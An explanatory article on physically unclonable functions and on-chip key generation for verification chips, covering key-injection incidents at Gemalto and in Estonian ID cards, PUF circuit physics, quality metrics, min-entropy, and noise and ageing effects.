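# Physically unclonable functions and on-chip key generation: keeping chip secrets from the factory that made the chip

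## Where a chip's secret key comes from, and who could copy it

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose output depends on random manufacturing variation, so chips of identical design give different outputs. Engineers use it to give a chip a secret key that nobody chose, wrote down or loaded from outside. Chips often use a secret to prove what they are to a remote party, and under one common way of making chips, some company has that secret before it is loaded into the chip. Creating the key inside the chip, with a PUF or another circuit, is meant to address this problem.

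### What a device key does

A chip's device key is the secret key that identifies it and on which its other keys depend. It is the private half of a key pair, and a computer generates both halves together. *Mobile-ID and smart cards by the example of Estonian ID-card* (2022), a University of Tartu page for students, explains that the private half makes digital signatures and the public half checks them. Anyone may have the public half, but the private half must stay secret, because a signature is only a number and any machine that holds the private half can produce equally valid ones.

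An attestation is a signed message from a chip stating what hardware it is and what software it runs. *Secure Boot and Remote Attestation in the Sanctum Processor* (Lebedev, Hogan and Devadas, 2018) describes a common sequence. When the processor starts, code in its permanent memory computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the software about to run and signs it with the private half of the chip's key pair. The manufacturer has already signed the public half with its own well-known key. A remote verifier checks both signatures and compares the hash with the one for the software it expected. Because the verifier never sees the chip, a laptop with a copy of the private half would pass the same checks.

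Suppose one state, the host, has a large data centre, and another state, its rival, wants to know what runs there, perhaps because the two have agreed to limit the training of AI systems. The rival cannot station people inside, so it relies on a verification chip in the building. The chip signs regular reports on the machines around it, and the rival reads them at home.

If the host gets a copy of the private half of the key, it can leave the real chip unused and have an ordinary server sign reports that all is in order, which will pass every check the rival makes. A rival with a copy can publish a signed report of a violation that never took place. It may also be able to steal confidential data, which the host's machines send to the chip over an encrypted connection. Those machines rely on a signature to confirm that the chip is at the other end, so a rival with the key and a foothold on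 the network can pose as the chip. *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains from the blockchain research company Flashbots, describes the same problem for ordinary users, who believe they are encrypting messages to a program on secure hardware while an adversary holds the decryption key.

A copy of the key does damage even if nobody uses it, because the host can dismiss a true report of a violation as a forgery if the rival might have the key. The rival cannot prove that the report is genuine, so it too should want a key that it could not have copied.

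### Injection, random numbers and PUFs

In key injection, a common practice, a machine outside the chip generates the key and writes it in, for instance by burning it into microscopic one-time fuses. Flashbots gives the provisioning secret in SGX, Intel's technology for running protected programs, as an example, but rules injection out because whoever generates the key can keep a copy. Lebedev and colleagues point out that even a correctly built processor can leave the factory with its key already exposed. A manufacturer that injects keys can also load the same key into several chips, or give keys away years after the sale.

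A true random number generator (TRNG) is a circuit that turns electrical noise into fresh random bits on every request. A chip can draw a random seed from its TRNG once, store it in memory that survives without power, such as fuses, and compute the key pair from it. Only the public key leaves the chip, for the manufacturer to sign. Apple's Secure Enclave, a security processor in its consumer devices, gets its key from a TRNG. The storage is the weak spot, because a blown fuse is fairly large and someone who opens the chip may be able to photograph it. Flashbots is also concerned about who can write to that storage or read the generator's output. It proposes a memory block whose only incoming wires run from the TRNG, and which accepts a key only after every other way of reading the TRNG, such as for factory tests, is turned off.

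A PUF needs no stored key, because the chip rebuilds the same key at each power-up by measuring its own physical variation. Lebedev and colleagues built a processor that does this on a reprogrammable chip. Its start-up code turns the PUF reading into a key pair, signs the trusted software with the private half, and immediately destroys that half. In *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (trusted execution environments, the protected areas in which chips like Intel's run sensitive code), Bellemare (2024) prefers a PUF to a true random number generator because a PUF doesn't need fuses to hold the key, which could be photographed, while Flashbots would use both.

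### What has happened to injected keys

On 19 February 2015 The Intercept (2015) published documents from the NSA whistleblower Edward Snowden on the theft of SIM card keys. A SIM card identifies a phone to its network with a secret key, the Ki. Gemalto, a company incorporated in the Netherlands, made some 2 billion SIM cards a year for about 450 operators. It burned a Ki into each card and sent the operator a file with the same keys. A Ki has no public half, so the network needs its own copy to check a phone. The American NSA and its British counterpart GCHQ targeted the files in transit. They searched the email of people at manufacturers and operators, and found that many suppliers sent keys by email or plain file transfer, with weak encryption or occasionally none.

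In trials between December 2009 and March 2010, a two-week search of 130 people's email produced nearly 8,000 keys that GCHQ could match to phones in ten countries. Another two-week search, of just six email addresses, produced 85,000. By June GCHQ had 300,000 keys for phones in Somalia, which was not on its list of countries of interest. The Intercept estimated that GCHQ collected millions of keys over three months of 2010. GCHQ also wrote on one slide that it had malware on several Gemalto computers and believed it had "their entire network".

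Gemalto (2015) replied six days after the story. It accepted that an operation by the two agencies "probably happened" and described two sophisticated intrusions that it had detected in June and July 2010. But it said the attackers had reached only its office networks, which held no SIM keys, so they could not have carried out a massive theft there. It also said that it had never sold cards to the Somali operator, and that only 38 of the 1,719 key exchanges in the agencies' own table came from SIM suppliers. Gemalto added that stolen keys would expose only old 2G phones. That is hard to reconcile with what the cryptographer Matthew Green had told The Intercept, which was that getting the keys would be essential on 3G and 4G because the encryption there is harder to break by other means.

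The only evidence that intruders got further into Gemalto's network is a boast on one slide, but Gemalto's quick internal inquiry is weak evidence that they didn't, since the company had the most to lose. Gemalto, which assumed for the sake of argument that the documents were genuine, did not deny that the agencies had intercepted keys in transit, but it disputed whose keys they were and how many could have been its own. Its remedy was to encrypt the files better. This does seem to protect keys in transit, since GCHQ's automated harvesting failed against Pakistani networks, which Gemalto confirmed used its secure transfer system. It does not protect the copies held by the sender and the recipient. The Intercept cited an earlier report that Australia's signals intelligence agency had taken some 1.8 million keys from an Indonesian operator.

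Estonia's identity card, which cardholders use to sign contracts and vote online, was supposed to be free of this problem. The state's contract with the manufacturer, again Gemalto, required each chip to generate its own private keys and never release them. When a critic suggested that the state might hold copies, Kivimägi, a security official at the Interior Ministry, answered in *Rebuttal* that nobody loads keys onto the card and that the card makes them itself from electronic noise.

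Using only public certificates, Parsovs (2020), in *Estonian Electronic Identity Card*, reports that the manufacturer generated the private keys for tens of thousands of cards outside the chip. In several cases it put the same private key into different people's cards, so they could impersonate each other. A shared key is evidence that the key came from outside the chip, because two chips that each use their own noise will not generate the same key by chance.

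Parsovs took his analysis to the state's Information System Authority in February 2017, according to the 2018 Postimees article *New ID-card fault could have been intentional*. The authority later asked Cybernetica, an Estonian technology firm, to check it. Cybernetica and Tartu researchers compared the statistics of the public keys and concluded that 74,581 cards had keys that came from outside the card. ID.ee's official notice, *The PBGB will replace nearly 12,500 ID-cards*, traces the fault to cards from 2011 to late 2014 that were renewed at police service points between July 2012 and July 2017. About 12,500 were still valid in 2018, and the police planned to cancel their certificates on 1 June. Officials knew of no misuse.

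Cybernetica's Arne Ansper guessed that a manufacturer would generate keys outside the chip for convenience, because a chip can take minutes or longer to generate a key and an outside computer is probably much faster. Gemalto denied the violation. The police sued in September 2018 for a penalty of 152 million euros. ERR News' *Police claim €152 million from ID card producer Gemalto* reports that they cited Cybernetica's view that the breach required the company's knowledge and deliberate action. In October, Gemalto filed its own claim over the collapse of settlement talks and insisted that it had not breached its obligations (Gemalto, 2018). Gemalto settled the case in 2021 by paying 2.2 million euros.

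No one has found evidence that anybody kept or stole the Estonian keys. But security audits missed the practice of generating keys outside the chips for five years, as Harrik noted in an article on Parsovs's doctoral thesis, and it was a mistake that exposed it. A more careful operator, who made every key distinct and imitated the chip's own statistics, would have left no evidence in the certificates. The chips also accepted keys from outside, so the rule that they must generate their own depended on the manufacturer following procedure. Parsovs wants a technical scheme that stays secure even if the manufacturer is malicious. Estonia began issuing a new generation of cards in 2026. Its partner for the next eight years is Thales, which bought Gemalto in 2019, according to Thales' announcement *Estonia Raises the Bar for Secure Digital Identity in Europe*.

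Even if nobody copies a key that a chip makes for itself, an attacker may be able to compute it. In 2017 Czech researchers showed that about 750,000 newer Estonian cards had generated their own keys using a shortcut that left too few possibilities. According to the University of Tartu page, computing one of those private keys from its public key would cost 20,000 dollars on average.

### From design to delivery

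Flashbots describes how a chip gets from design to buyer. A design team writes the chip's logic as code, and licensed software turns the code into a layered image of the circuit. The team often buys design blocks from other companies and always depends on a kit of standard parts from the fab, the factory that makes the chip. The fab prints the image onto silicon layer by layer. Testers then connect to the circuits to find and remove faulty chips, using a kind of access that the finished product should not allow, and packagers seal the silicon in its casing. As many as ten parties may handle the chip between the fab and the buyer, and the chip gets its key somewhere along the way.

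Every chip of one design is made from the same image, so the image cannot contain a key unique to one chip. A PUF key exists in a sense as soon as the fab has finished, because the variation is already in the silicon, though nobody has measured it yet. The table shows who could copy each kind of key if every party builds and handles the chip as the design prescribes. Injected keys are assumed to be added at the testing stage.

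| Stage | Injected key | TRNG key in storage | PUF key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | No key yet | No key yet | No key yet |
| Fabrication | No key yet | No key yet | The fab, if it powers the circuit and can read it |
| Testing | Whoever runs the machine that generates and loads the keys | Testers, if the chip makes its key while test connections are open | Testers, if test connections reach the PUF |
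| Packaging | The same operator, and anyone with access to its records | Packagers, if the connections are still open | Packagers, if the connections are still open |
| Delivery | All of these, and anyone who receives or intercepts a key file | Someone who physically attacks the chip | Someone who physically attacks the chip |

With a TRNG, the maker can choose when the key is generated. Flashbots suggests waiting until the operator has received the chip, or until someone has inspected it, so that it matters less who handled the chip earlier. This creates a problem in a hostile data centre, because the operator is the host. The rival would have to be sure that the public key on its list came from the chip and not from another server.

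The list of genuine chips' public keys is a weak point in any case. A verifier needs it to check that a signature came from a genuine chip, and Flashbots counts phony certificates among the most obvious weaknesses in the whole chain. Whoever controls the list can generate a new key pair on a laptop, add the public key as a genuine chip's, and sign anything with the private key, without copying any chip's key.

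### Three adversaries

According to Bellemare, people who trust a chip such as Intel's now assume, among other things, that nobody learned its root secret during manufacture, that the manufacturer built it to its design, and that someone holding the chip cannot extract the secret cheaply. A different adversary threatens each assumption.

A curious manufacturer builds the chip as designed but tries to learn its secrets. Lebedev and colleagues assumed this opponent for their PUF processor. It adds no back door and endorses the right start-up code, but it reads whatever it can and may run the key derivation many times with different settings to learn from the results. Injection gives such a manufacturer the chip's secret key. Generating the key inside the chip can keep it from the manufacturer, provided that the test connections do not reach the key. This also protects the key when an honest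 manufacturer has spies in its network or receives a court order, because the manufacturer has no copy to lose or surrender.

A malicious manufacturer may also alter the chip by adding a hardware Trojan, a hidden change to the circuit that leaks secrets or weakens security. Bellemare includes the manufacturer's suppliers in this threat, because a Trojan can arrive inside a circuit block that the designers bought as well as be added at the fab, and quotes a warning that one malicious employee is enough. Generating the key on the chip gives little protection against this adversary, because the manufacturer may be able to predict the output of the circuit that generates it. Gemalto's conduct in Estonia falls somewhere between that of a curious manufacturer and a malicious one, since the evidence suggests that it violated the procedure around the chip without altering the chip itself.

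The holder attacks the finished chip. It can study the chip on a bench with probes, microscopes and power meters for as long as it likes, and Bellemare assumes that it also has unlimited skill and money. Commercial designs such as SGX exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, so some users run them only at a cloud company they trust to guard the machines. This doesn't work for a verification chip, because the host state guards the machines.

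How these dangers combine depends on who made the chip. If the host's own industry made it, a malicious manufacturer and the holder can work together against the rival, which is the rival's worst case. If the rival's industry made it, the host has to fear a back door and false accusations, while the rival still has to fear that the host will attack the chip in a lab. Using a fab in a third country doesn't remove either side's worries, because either state could bribe or hack the fab or pressure its government.

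## How chip-to-chip variation is turned into bits

A PUF key is derived from chip-to-chip variation, so a fab that could choose that variation, or predict it from its production records, would know the key without reading the chip. How well a fab could do either depends on transistor physics and on the circuit that reads the transistors.

### Where the variation comes from

A transistor is a switch that turns on when the voltage at its gate passes a level called the threshold voltage. Fabs set this level partly by shooting foreign atoms, called dopants, into the silicon under the gate. They control the average dose but not where each atom lands. If a small transistor gets 100 dopant atoms on average, the actual number typically varies by about 10 (the square root of 100), so two transistors with identical designs turn on at slightly different voltages. *Physically Unclonable Functions for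 Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (Taghi Zadeh and Ahmadi, 2026) lists line-edge roughness as another cause of this variation. The printed edges of a gate are slightly ragged, so its length varies slightly between transistors.

Smaller transistors vary more because they have less area over which random manufacturing variations can average out. By a common rule of thumb, the typical difference between the threshold voltages of two neighbouring transistors is A/√(WL), where W and L are the width and length of the gate and A is a constant of the manufacturing process. If A is 3 millivolt-micrometres, a gate measuring 0.1 micrometres on each side gives a typical difference of 30 millivolts. PUF designers want such differences, which designers of ordinary circuits have to work around.

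Some variation is systematic, though. A fab makes many chips at once on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and conditions such as temperature and pressure change smoothly across it. Much of this pattern repeats from wafer to wafer, so the fab can partly predict it. *UNBIAS PUF* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2017) warns that PUFs from the same region of different wafers can behave alike, which would help an attacker who knew where on its wafer a chip came from. Designers usually counter this by comparing two adjacent components. The systematic shift is nearly the same in both, so it cancels out and leaves mostly random local variation.

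### Memory cells, oscillators and races

The most widely available PUF uses static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory inside nearly every processor. An SRAM cell stores one bit using six transistors. Four form two inverters, circuits whose output is the opposite of their input. The output of each inverter feeds the input of the other. The remaining two transistors connect the cell to the wires for reading and writing. The loop formed by the inverters has two stable states, either left side high and right side low, or the reverse.

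When the power is off, both sides of the cell are at zero volts. As the supply voltage rises, each inverter has a low input and so starts to pull its output up. The inverter whose pull-up transistor has the lower threshold starts slightly sooner. Its rising output feeds the other inverter and pulls the other inverter's output back down, which lets the first output rise further. This feedback amplifies the small initial difference until the cell settles at 0 or 1 without any value having been written to it.

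If the mismatch in a cell is large, the same side wins at every power-up, but when the two sides are almost balanced, electrical noise decides and the bit may change from one power-up to the next. Zeinzinger, Langer and colleagues compared 14 units each of two closely related microcontrollers (small single-chip computers) in *Comparative Analysis of SRAM PUF Temperature Susceptibility on Embedded Systems* (2026, first published by IEEE in 2023). They averaged 50 readings per unit at 25 °C to get a reference pattern. New readings at the same temperature differed from the reference in 3.87% of bits on one model and 4.24% on the other.

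The same study describes two drawbacks of using ordinary memory this way. A normal reset usually does not cut the memory's power, so old data stays in place and the PUF pattern appears only after a full power cycle. The start-up software also has to overwrite the pattern after using it, or any program that can read that part of the memory can read the PUF.

A ring-oscillator PUF measures speed instead. A ring oscillator is an odd number of inverters in a loop. Each trip round the loop inverts the signal, so it keeps flipping at a rate that depends on the delays of the transistors. *Introduction to Physically Unclonable Functions* (Garcia-Bosque, Díez-Señorans and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual scheme. The chip has an array of identical rings. It selects two, runs a counter on each and compares the counts. The output is 1 if the first ring was faster and 0 if it was slower.

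Gassend, Clarke and colleagues (2002), in *Silicon Physical Random Functions*, measured how large the differences between chips are compared with measurement noise. They put the same loops in the same places on several FPGAs, chips that users can rewire by loading a new configuration. They used the ratio between two loops' speeds because heat slows both loops by a similar proportion. This ratio varied by about 30 parts per million across repeated measurements on one chip, and by 5,000 to 30,000 parts per million across chips. At the loop speed and counting time they report, a counter reaches roughly 350,000, so the noise is about ten counts and the difference between chips is in the thousands.

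Comparing rings in pairs can yield fewer bits of randomness than there are comparisons. Twenty rings allow 190 pairwise comparisons. But Garcia-Bosque and colleagues point out that if the first ring is faster than the second and the second is faster than the third, the first must be faster than the third. Together, the 190 results give only the order of the rings from fastest to slowest. Twenty rings have 20! possible orders, so the comparisons contain at most log₂(20!), or about 61, bits of information. Using each ring in only one comparison avoids the overlap but yields just ten bits.

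An arbiter PUF races two copies of a signal, which enter two paths at the same moment. The paths run through a series of stages, each with two electronic switches. The input, called the challenge, has one bit for each stage. If the bit is 0, the signals go straight through the stage, and if it is 1, they swap paths. At the end, a latch called the arbiter outputs a 1 or a 0 depending on which signal arrived first. With 64 stages there are 2⁶⁴ possible challenges, each of which sends the signals through a different combination of switches.

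The two paths have to match in the layout, or the same path will tend to be faster on every chip. Gassend and colleagues plotted the delay for every challenge in a related 12-stage circuit on two FPGAs. The large-scale pattern was identical, and the chips differed only in the fine detail. The shared pattern came from the wiring, so an attacker with the design could predict it. The remaining randomness comes from a few delays per stage, so an attacker who collects enough answers from an arbiter PUF can often compute the rest.

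### Bits set after manufacture

In the circuits above, the variation exists as soon as the fab has finished. Some other PUFs get their bits in a later step.

An oxide-breakdown PUF relies on random weak spots in the insulating layer under a transistor's gate, a layer only a few nanometres thick. In one design, the chip applies a high voltage to two such transistors at once. The weaker layer breaks down and starts to conduct, which lowers the voltage across the other transistor and keeps its layer intact. The bit records which layer broke. A broken layer conducts far better than an intact one, so these bits hardly ever change between readings and need little or no correction. However, the damage remains even without power, so someone who opens the chip can look for it, as with a fuse.

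Resistive memory stores data in the electrical resistance of a thin insulating film. In a step called forming, an initial high voltage pulls oxygen out of the film and leaves a thin conducting filament whose shape varies randomly from cell to cell. A PUF can use the resistance of these filaments, but that resistance tends to drift. Garrard, Hardy and colleagues (2025), in *Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory to Create a Strong Physically Unclonable Function*, therefore skip forming. They drive a tiny current through an unformed cell on each of two chips and compare the voltages. The randomness in their version comes from fabrication, as it does in SRAM.

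Magnetic memory lets the user set the bits more than once. *Reconfigurable Physical Unclonable Function based on SOT-MRAM Chips* (2025) describes a 128-kilobit chip that does this. Heat disturbs the magnet in each cell, so whether a write pulse switches the cell is a matter of probability, which rises with the voltage. At an intermediate voltage, only some cells switch. Repeating the step gives the chip a new set of responses, which the memory holds for more than ten years.

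Such a device is similar to a true random number generator with a memory attached. With either, the key need not exist while the chip is at the fab, but whoever sets the bits may be able to read or choose them.

### Weak and strong PUFs

Engineers call a PUF weak if it has few possible inputs, or challenges, and strong if it has a very large number. In an SRAM PUF, the challenge is a memory address. *DUFT* (Imam, Zafar and Munir, 2026) puts the number of addresses between 2¹⁰ and 2³⁰, few enough for an attacker with access to read them all. The arbiter PUF is the standard example of a strong PUF. *A new Definition and Classification of Physical Unclonable Functions* (Plaga and Merli, 2015) explains that the security of strong PUFs relies on how long it takes to read their responses. An attacker who holds the chip for a limited time cannot try every challenge and doesn't know which ones the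 verifier will use.

"Strong" and "weak" describe only the number of inputs a PUF accepts, so a strong PUF may be easy to break, and a weak one may be perfectly secure as long as its bits never leave the chip. Having many inputs also doesn't mean that a PUF has much randomness. Garrard and colleagues count about 80 million usable combinations of cell pair and current and use 256 of them for each response, which gives an enormous number of possible challenges, but all the responses come from two arrays of 4,096 cells. Gassend and colleagues pointed out in 2002 that, in general, the number of physical parameters that define a PUF grows only in proportion to its size. Imam and colleagues built a scheme that enlarges the input space by reading SRAM addresses in a secret order, but they still say there is no way to turn a weak PUF into a strong one.

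A verification chip needs a weak PUF, from which it can compute an ordinary key pair and publish the public key. With a strong PUF, a verifier records some challenges and responses while it has the chip, and later sends one of the challenges and checks the answer. Gassend and colleagues note that the verifier can use each pair only once and has to keep the whole list secret. *Controlled Physical Random Functions and Applications*, by Gassend, van Dijk and colleagues, adds that there is no direct equivalent of publishing a public key. The verifier therefore holds the answers that an impostor would need, so the host could again dismiss a true report as a forgery.

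### Scoring a PUF

Engineers judge PUFs mainly by fractional Hamming distance, the share of positions at which two strings of bits differ. Suppose three chips each produce eight bits:

| Chip | First reading | Share of 1s |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10110010 | 50% |
| B | 11010110 | 62.5% |
| C | 00111010 | 50% |

Uniqueness is the average distance between different chips. For k chips with responses R₁ to Rₖ of L bits each, it is

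U = 2/(k(k−1)) × Σ d(Rᵢ, Rⱼ)/L,

where d counts the positions that differ and the sum runs over every pair of chips. A and B differ in three positions, A and C in two, and B and C in five. The distances are 37.5%, 25% and 62.5%, so the uniqueness is 41.7%. The ideal is 50%, because two fair coins disagree half the time.

Reliability is 100% minus the average distance between a chip's first reading and its later ones. If chip A gives 10110110 the next time, one of its eight bits has changed, so the bit error rate is 12.5% and the reliability is 87.5%. Uniformity, shown in the last column, is the share of 1s in one chip's response, and its ideal is also 50%.

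A fourth measure, bit aliasing, is the share of chips that have a 1 in a given column, or bit position. In the example, every chip has a 1 in the fourth and seventh positions and a 0 in the eighth. This means little with three chips, since three fair coin flips all match a quarter of the time. If 32 chips all matched at those positions, an attacker could guess a chip's bits there without touching it.

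Real designs vary considerably on these measures. Wang and colleagues built a variant of the arbiter PUF on seven FPGA boards without matching the paths. The same path tended to be faster on every board, so they timed both paths and used one of the middle binary digits of the difference. *ioPUF+* (Porlapothula, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) uses the pull-up and pull-down resistors that an ordinary microcontroller already has on its pins. Each chip measures ten of each and compares every pair of the twenty readings, which gives 190 bits. An advantage over SRAM is that the chip can do this at any time and erase the key after each use.

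| Design | Units tested | Uniqueness | Bit error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed paths (Wang and colleagues) | 7 | 45.1% | 5.9% |
| Resistive memory (Garrard and colleagues) | 7 | 50.0% | 0.03% |
| Pin resistors, raw bits (Porlapothula and colleagues) | 32 | 12.0% | 0% |
| Pin resistors, after hashing (Porlapothula and colleagues) | 32 | 50.3% | 0% |

These error rates are for steady conditions and are not quite comparable, because Garrard and colleagues got theirs after discarding about a third of the cells for erratic readings, and then about 12% of the remaining pairs because the two cells were too similar to compare reliably. Seven units is also a small sample for any claim about a whole production line.

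### Min-entropy, and why 50% proves little

The pin-resistor figures with and without hashing come from the same 32 chips. The raw responses were poor, since only 23.6% of the bits were 1s and uniqueness, the share of positions in which two chips differ, was just 12%. Porlapothula and colleagues ran each response through SHA-256, a standard hash function, which raised uniqueness to 50.3%. They consider this a substantial improvement in randomness and suitability for cryptography.

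That conclusion does not follow, because a good hash function turns any two different inputs into outputs that differ in about half their bits. Hashing the serial numbers 1, 2 and 3 would also give a uniqueness near 50%, and anyone could compute the results. Hashing cannot add randomness. The input here is the order of twenty readings, so the response contains at most 61 bits of randomness, the same as for twenty ring oscillators, however long it is. The real figure is probably well below that, given how alike the raw responses were. A state could try all 2⁶¹ possibilities.

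Even without a hash, perfect scores can be misleading. Suppose the three chips had read 00001111, 00110011 and 01010101. Each pair differs in exactly four places and each string is half 1s, so uniqueness and uniformity are both exactly 50%, but the strings follow an obvious pattern. Noise can also produce a good score. When Wang and colleagues used the lowest digits of their time difference, the distance between chips was 50%, but so was the distance between two readings of the same chip.

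What matters for a key is the chance that an attacker guesses it. Min-entropy measures this as

H = −log₂(p),

where p is the probability that the attacker's single best guess is right. A perfectly random 128-bit key has a min-entropy of 128 bits. Now take an SRAM cell that starts as 1 on 60% of chips. The best guess is 1, which is right 60% of the time, so the cell holds −log₂(0.6) = 0.74 bits. If 256 such cells are independent of one another, together they hold about 189 bits instead of 256, and a 128-bit key needs at least 174 of them before any loss to error correction. If neighbouring cells tend to agree, the total is lower again.

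This loss barely affects uniqueness. Two chips differ at such a cell with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%, which is close to the ideal 50% even though a quarter of the entropy is gone. The loss may not affect uniformity at all. If half the positions are biased towards 1 and the other half towards 0, every chip will have about as many 1s as 0s, but an attacker who knows each position's bias still has the same advantage.

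A design can make up for a weak source by reading more of it. Imam and colleagues estimate the min-entropy per bit from measurements of the memory. They use that estimate and the error rate to calculate how many addresses their scheme must read for the estimated total min-entropy to reach 128 bits.

Such an estimate is only as reliable as its assumptions. Statistical tests can detect a bias or correlation that someone thought to look for, but they cannot rule out that someone knows a rule that generates the bits. This limitation matters most when the chip's manufacturer is the suspected party.

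### From missile tags to "manufacturer resistance"

The idea of identifying an object by its random structure predates its use on chips. In 1983 Don Bauder of Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, proposed using it to protect banknotes against counterfeiting. Sandia later developed it for arms control, to mark missiles so that inspectors could count them. In *Reflective Particle Technology for Identification of Critical Components*, Tolk reports Bauder's rules about copying: anyone with the same technology can duplicate a pattern made to a specified design, and the hardest pattern to copy is a multidimensional one produced by a random process.

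Sandia developed its reflective-particle tag for items limited by START, the American–Soviet treaty on strategic weapons, according to Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues in *Passive Optical Tag for Complex Geometric Applications with Non-Contact Reader*. The tag was a patch of clear adhesive full of crushed hematite crystals. An inspector lit it from at least two angles, recorded the pattern of glints each time, and compared the images with earlier ones. A forger would have had to position thousands of tiny reflectors precisely. Tolk assumed a determined adversary who had the tag for years and might, for some systems, spend several million dollars copying each one.

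In 2001 Ravikanth Pappu proposed what he called physical one-way functions. His device was a transparent block with bubbles in it. A laser beam shone through the block produced a speckled pattern that depended on the beam's exact position and angle, so one block gave many different responses. Gassend and colleagues applied the idea to ordinary silicon in 2002 and introduced the abbreviation PUF. Separate groups at Philips and the University of Massachusetts introduced the SRAM version in 2007.

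The 2002 paper also claims that its silicon PUFs are "manufacturer resistant", the property that matters most when nobody trusts the fab. A type of PUF is manufacturer resistant if it is technically impossible to produce two identical ones with a polynomial amount of resources, which means roughly an effort that does not become unmanageable as the PUF gets bigger. Gassend and colleagues say their PUFs qualify because they use circuit characteristics that the fabrication process cannot control. Their later paper describes such a PUF as a mystery even to its manufacturer. It suggests checking that the manufacturer uses the densest process available, where relative variation is greatest.

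The premise that the manufacturer cannot control the variation is reasonable for local randomness. Fabs have a strong commercial motive to eliminate this randomness but have not managed to. They can influence its size, and the 2002 paper remarks that a fab could increase the variation by regulating temperature and pressure less tightly. But changing the overall spread is very different from choosing which transistor has the lower threshold in each of a few hundred neighbouring pairs on a particular chip. *Synthesis of a Semiconducting 2D Material for Novel Strong PUFs* (2023) explicitly lists the manufacturer's inability to control the gate delays as a security assumption of the arbiter PUF.

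Even if the premise holds, manufacturer resistance only prevents the fab from making a second physical copy of a PUF. It does not stop the fab from reading the original, and a PUF that makes a key has to be secret as well as hard to copy. Plaga and Merli treat these as separate aims, and point out that SRAM and ring-oscillator PUFs have no mechanism that prevents a readout. A fab that powers up a finished chip and records its start-up pattern can compute the key on any computer. Missile tags did not have this problem, because the inspectors' pictures of the glints were no use to a forger who couldn't build the pattern.

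The claim also assumes that the circuit on the chip is the one in the design. The later paper by Gassend and colleagues gives the example of a "digital PUF", a sealed package that computes every response from a stored key. From outside, it behaves like any other PUF, but whoever chose the key can make as many copies as they like. Garcia-Bosque and colleagues write that physical unclonability makes it unnecessary to trust the manufacturer, but this is true only if the manufacturer builds the PUF as designed and cannot read it afterwards.

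## How noise, temperature and ageing change the bits

A chip with a PUF has to rebuild the same key at every power-up. If one input bit is wrong, the chip gets a completely different key pair, and its signatures don't match the verifier's stored public key. Raw PUF bits are far too unstable for this. If each bit has a 5% chance of differing from its first reading, the chance that all 128 bits match is 0.95¹²⁸, or 0.14%. On average, about six will differ.

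In general, an N-bit key fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the bit error rate. *ASCH-PUF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual requirement at one failed key in a million. For a 128-bit key, that allows each bit to be wrong only about once in 100 million readings. Error-correcting codes provide most of this reliability, but stronger codes need more circuitry, so designers also try to make the bits steadier.

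### Noise, temperature and supply voltage

Heat makes the electrons in a transistor move at random, so the current fluctuates slightly. This thermal noise matters only in cells whose two sides are nearly balanced. Suppose the mismatches across a memory follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 millivolts, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3 millivolts. Then about 3.2% of the bits, or arctan(3/30)/π, come out opposite to the value their cell's mismatch favours.

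A minority of cells causes nearly all of these errors. Wang, Selimis and colleagues tested 16 microcontroller boards and found that 85.9% of cells gave the same value at 1,000 power-ups in a row (*Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers*, 2020). All four authors worked at Intrinsic ID, a Dutch company that sold SRAM PUFs and is now part of the American chip-design firm Synopsys.

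A change of temperature alters the mismatch itself. Transistor thresholds fall by different amounts as a chip warms up, so a cell that leans slightly towards 1 at 25 °C may lean towards 0 at 50 °C. Errors increase as the temperature moves away from that at enrolment, the first reading, when the chip fixes its key. When Zeinzinger and colleagues took their 28 boards, made on a 90-nanometre process, from 25 °C to 10 °C and 50 °C, the average error rate rose from about 4% to between 5% and 8%, and the worst reading reached 11.4%. A chip enrolled on a cool factory bench and then installed in a hot server therefore starts with a higher error rate.

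Newer processes seem to cope better with heat in terms of noise but worse in terms of bias. *Reliability Analysis of FinFET-Based SRAM PUFs* (Masoumian, Selimis and colleagues, 2022) reports low noise and only a marginal effect of temperature at 16, 14 and 7 nanometres. But *Modeling and Analysis of SRAM PUF Bias Patterns* (2023), by an overlapping team, reports stripes in the start-up values of a 14-nanometre and a 7-nanometre chip. Alternate blocks of cells leaned towards 1 and towards 0, and on the 7-nanometre chip this bias grew with temperature. The team attributes the stripes to slightly unequal supply wires to a cell's two inverters, which slow one side, and to a layout that mirrors alternate blocks. The bias was modest, with under 60% of a block's cells on the favoured side, but an attacker could learn the pattern from another chip of the same model. It therefore reduces both min-entropy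 and reliability somewhat.

*Securing Chips From Extreme Heat to Cold* (gHale, 2026) reports that error rates in conventional silicon PUFs rise at temperatures above 85 °C. It describes a PUF from Zhejiang University made instead of memristors, metal-oxide devices in which a voltage pulse forms a temporary conducting path. The paths decay at different rates, and these differences give the PUF its bits. Its error rate was about 0.019% at 150 °C, but the prototype is a grid of only 32 by 32 devices and lacks the amplifying circuits of a finished chip.

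The supply voltage level appears to matter little for SRAM. *Detecting Recycled Commodity SoCs* (2017) reports a negligible effect between 3.125 and 3.50 volts on three microcontrollers. Evidence is mixed on whether it matters how fast the voltage rises at power-up. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) cites experiments in which start-up values depended strongly on the speed of the rise. Simulations of a 14-nanometre process in *Modeling and Analysis of Aging Impact on SRAM PUFs* (Masoumian, Maes and colleagues, 2025) showed only slightly fewer errors with a slow rise than with a fast one.

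### How a cell wears towards the opposite value

The main ageing mechanism in SRAM PUFs is bias temperature instability (BTI). While a transistor is switched on, the electric field across the insulating layer under its gate gradually traps charge, which raises the threshold voltage. Heat and high voltage speed this up. Some of the damage fades after the power goes off, and the rest is permanent. The transistors that pull a cell's outputs up usually degrade most.

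A cell that holds its start-up value ages the transistor that produced that value. Suppose the left pull-up transistor has a threshold of 400 millivolts and the right one has a threshold of 410. The left transistor turns on first, and the cell starts as 1. While the cell holds the 1, the left transistor stays on and ages, while the right one stays off. Once the left threshold has risen by 8 millivolts, the gap is only 2 millivolts and noise will often flip the bit. After a rise of 15 millivolts, the cell will usually start as 0.

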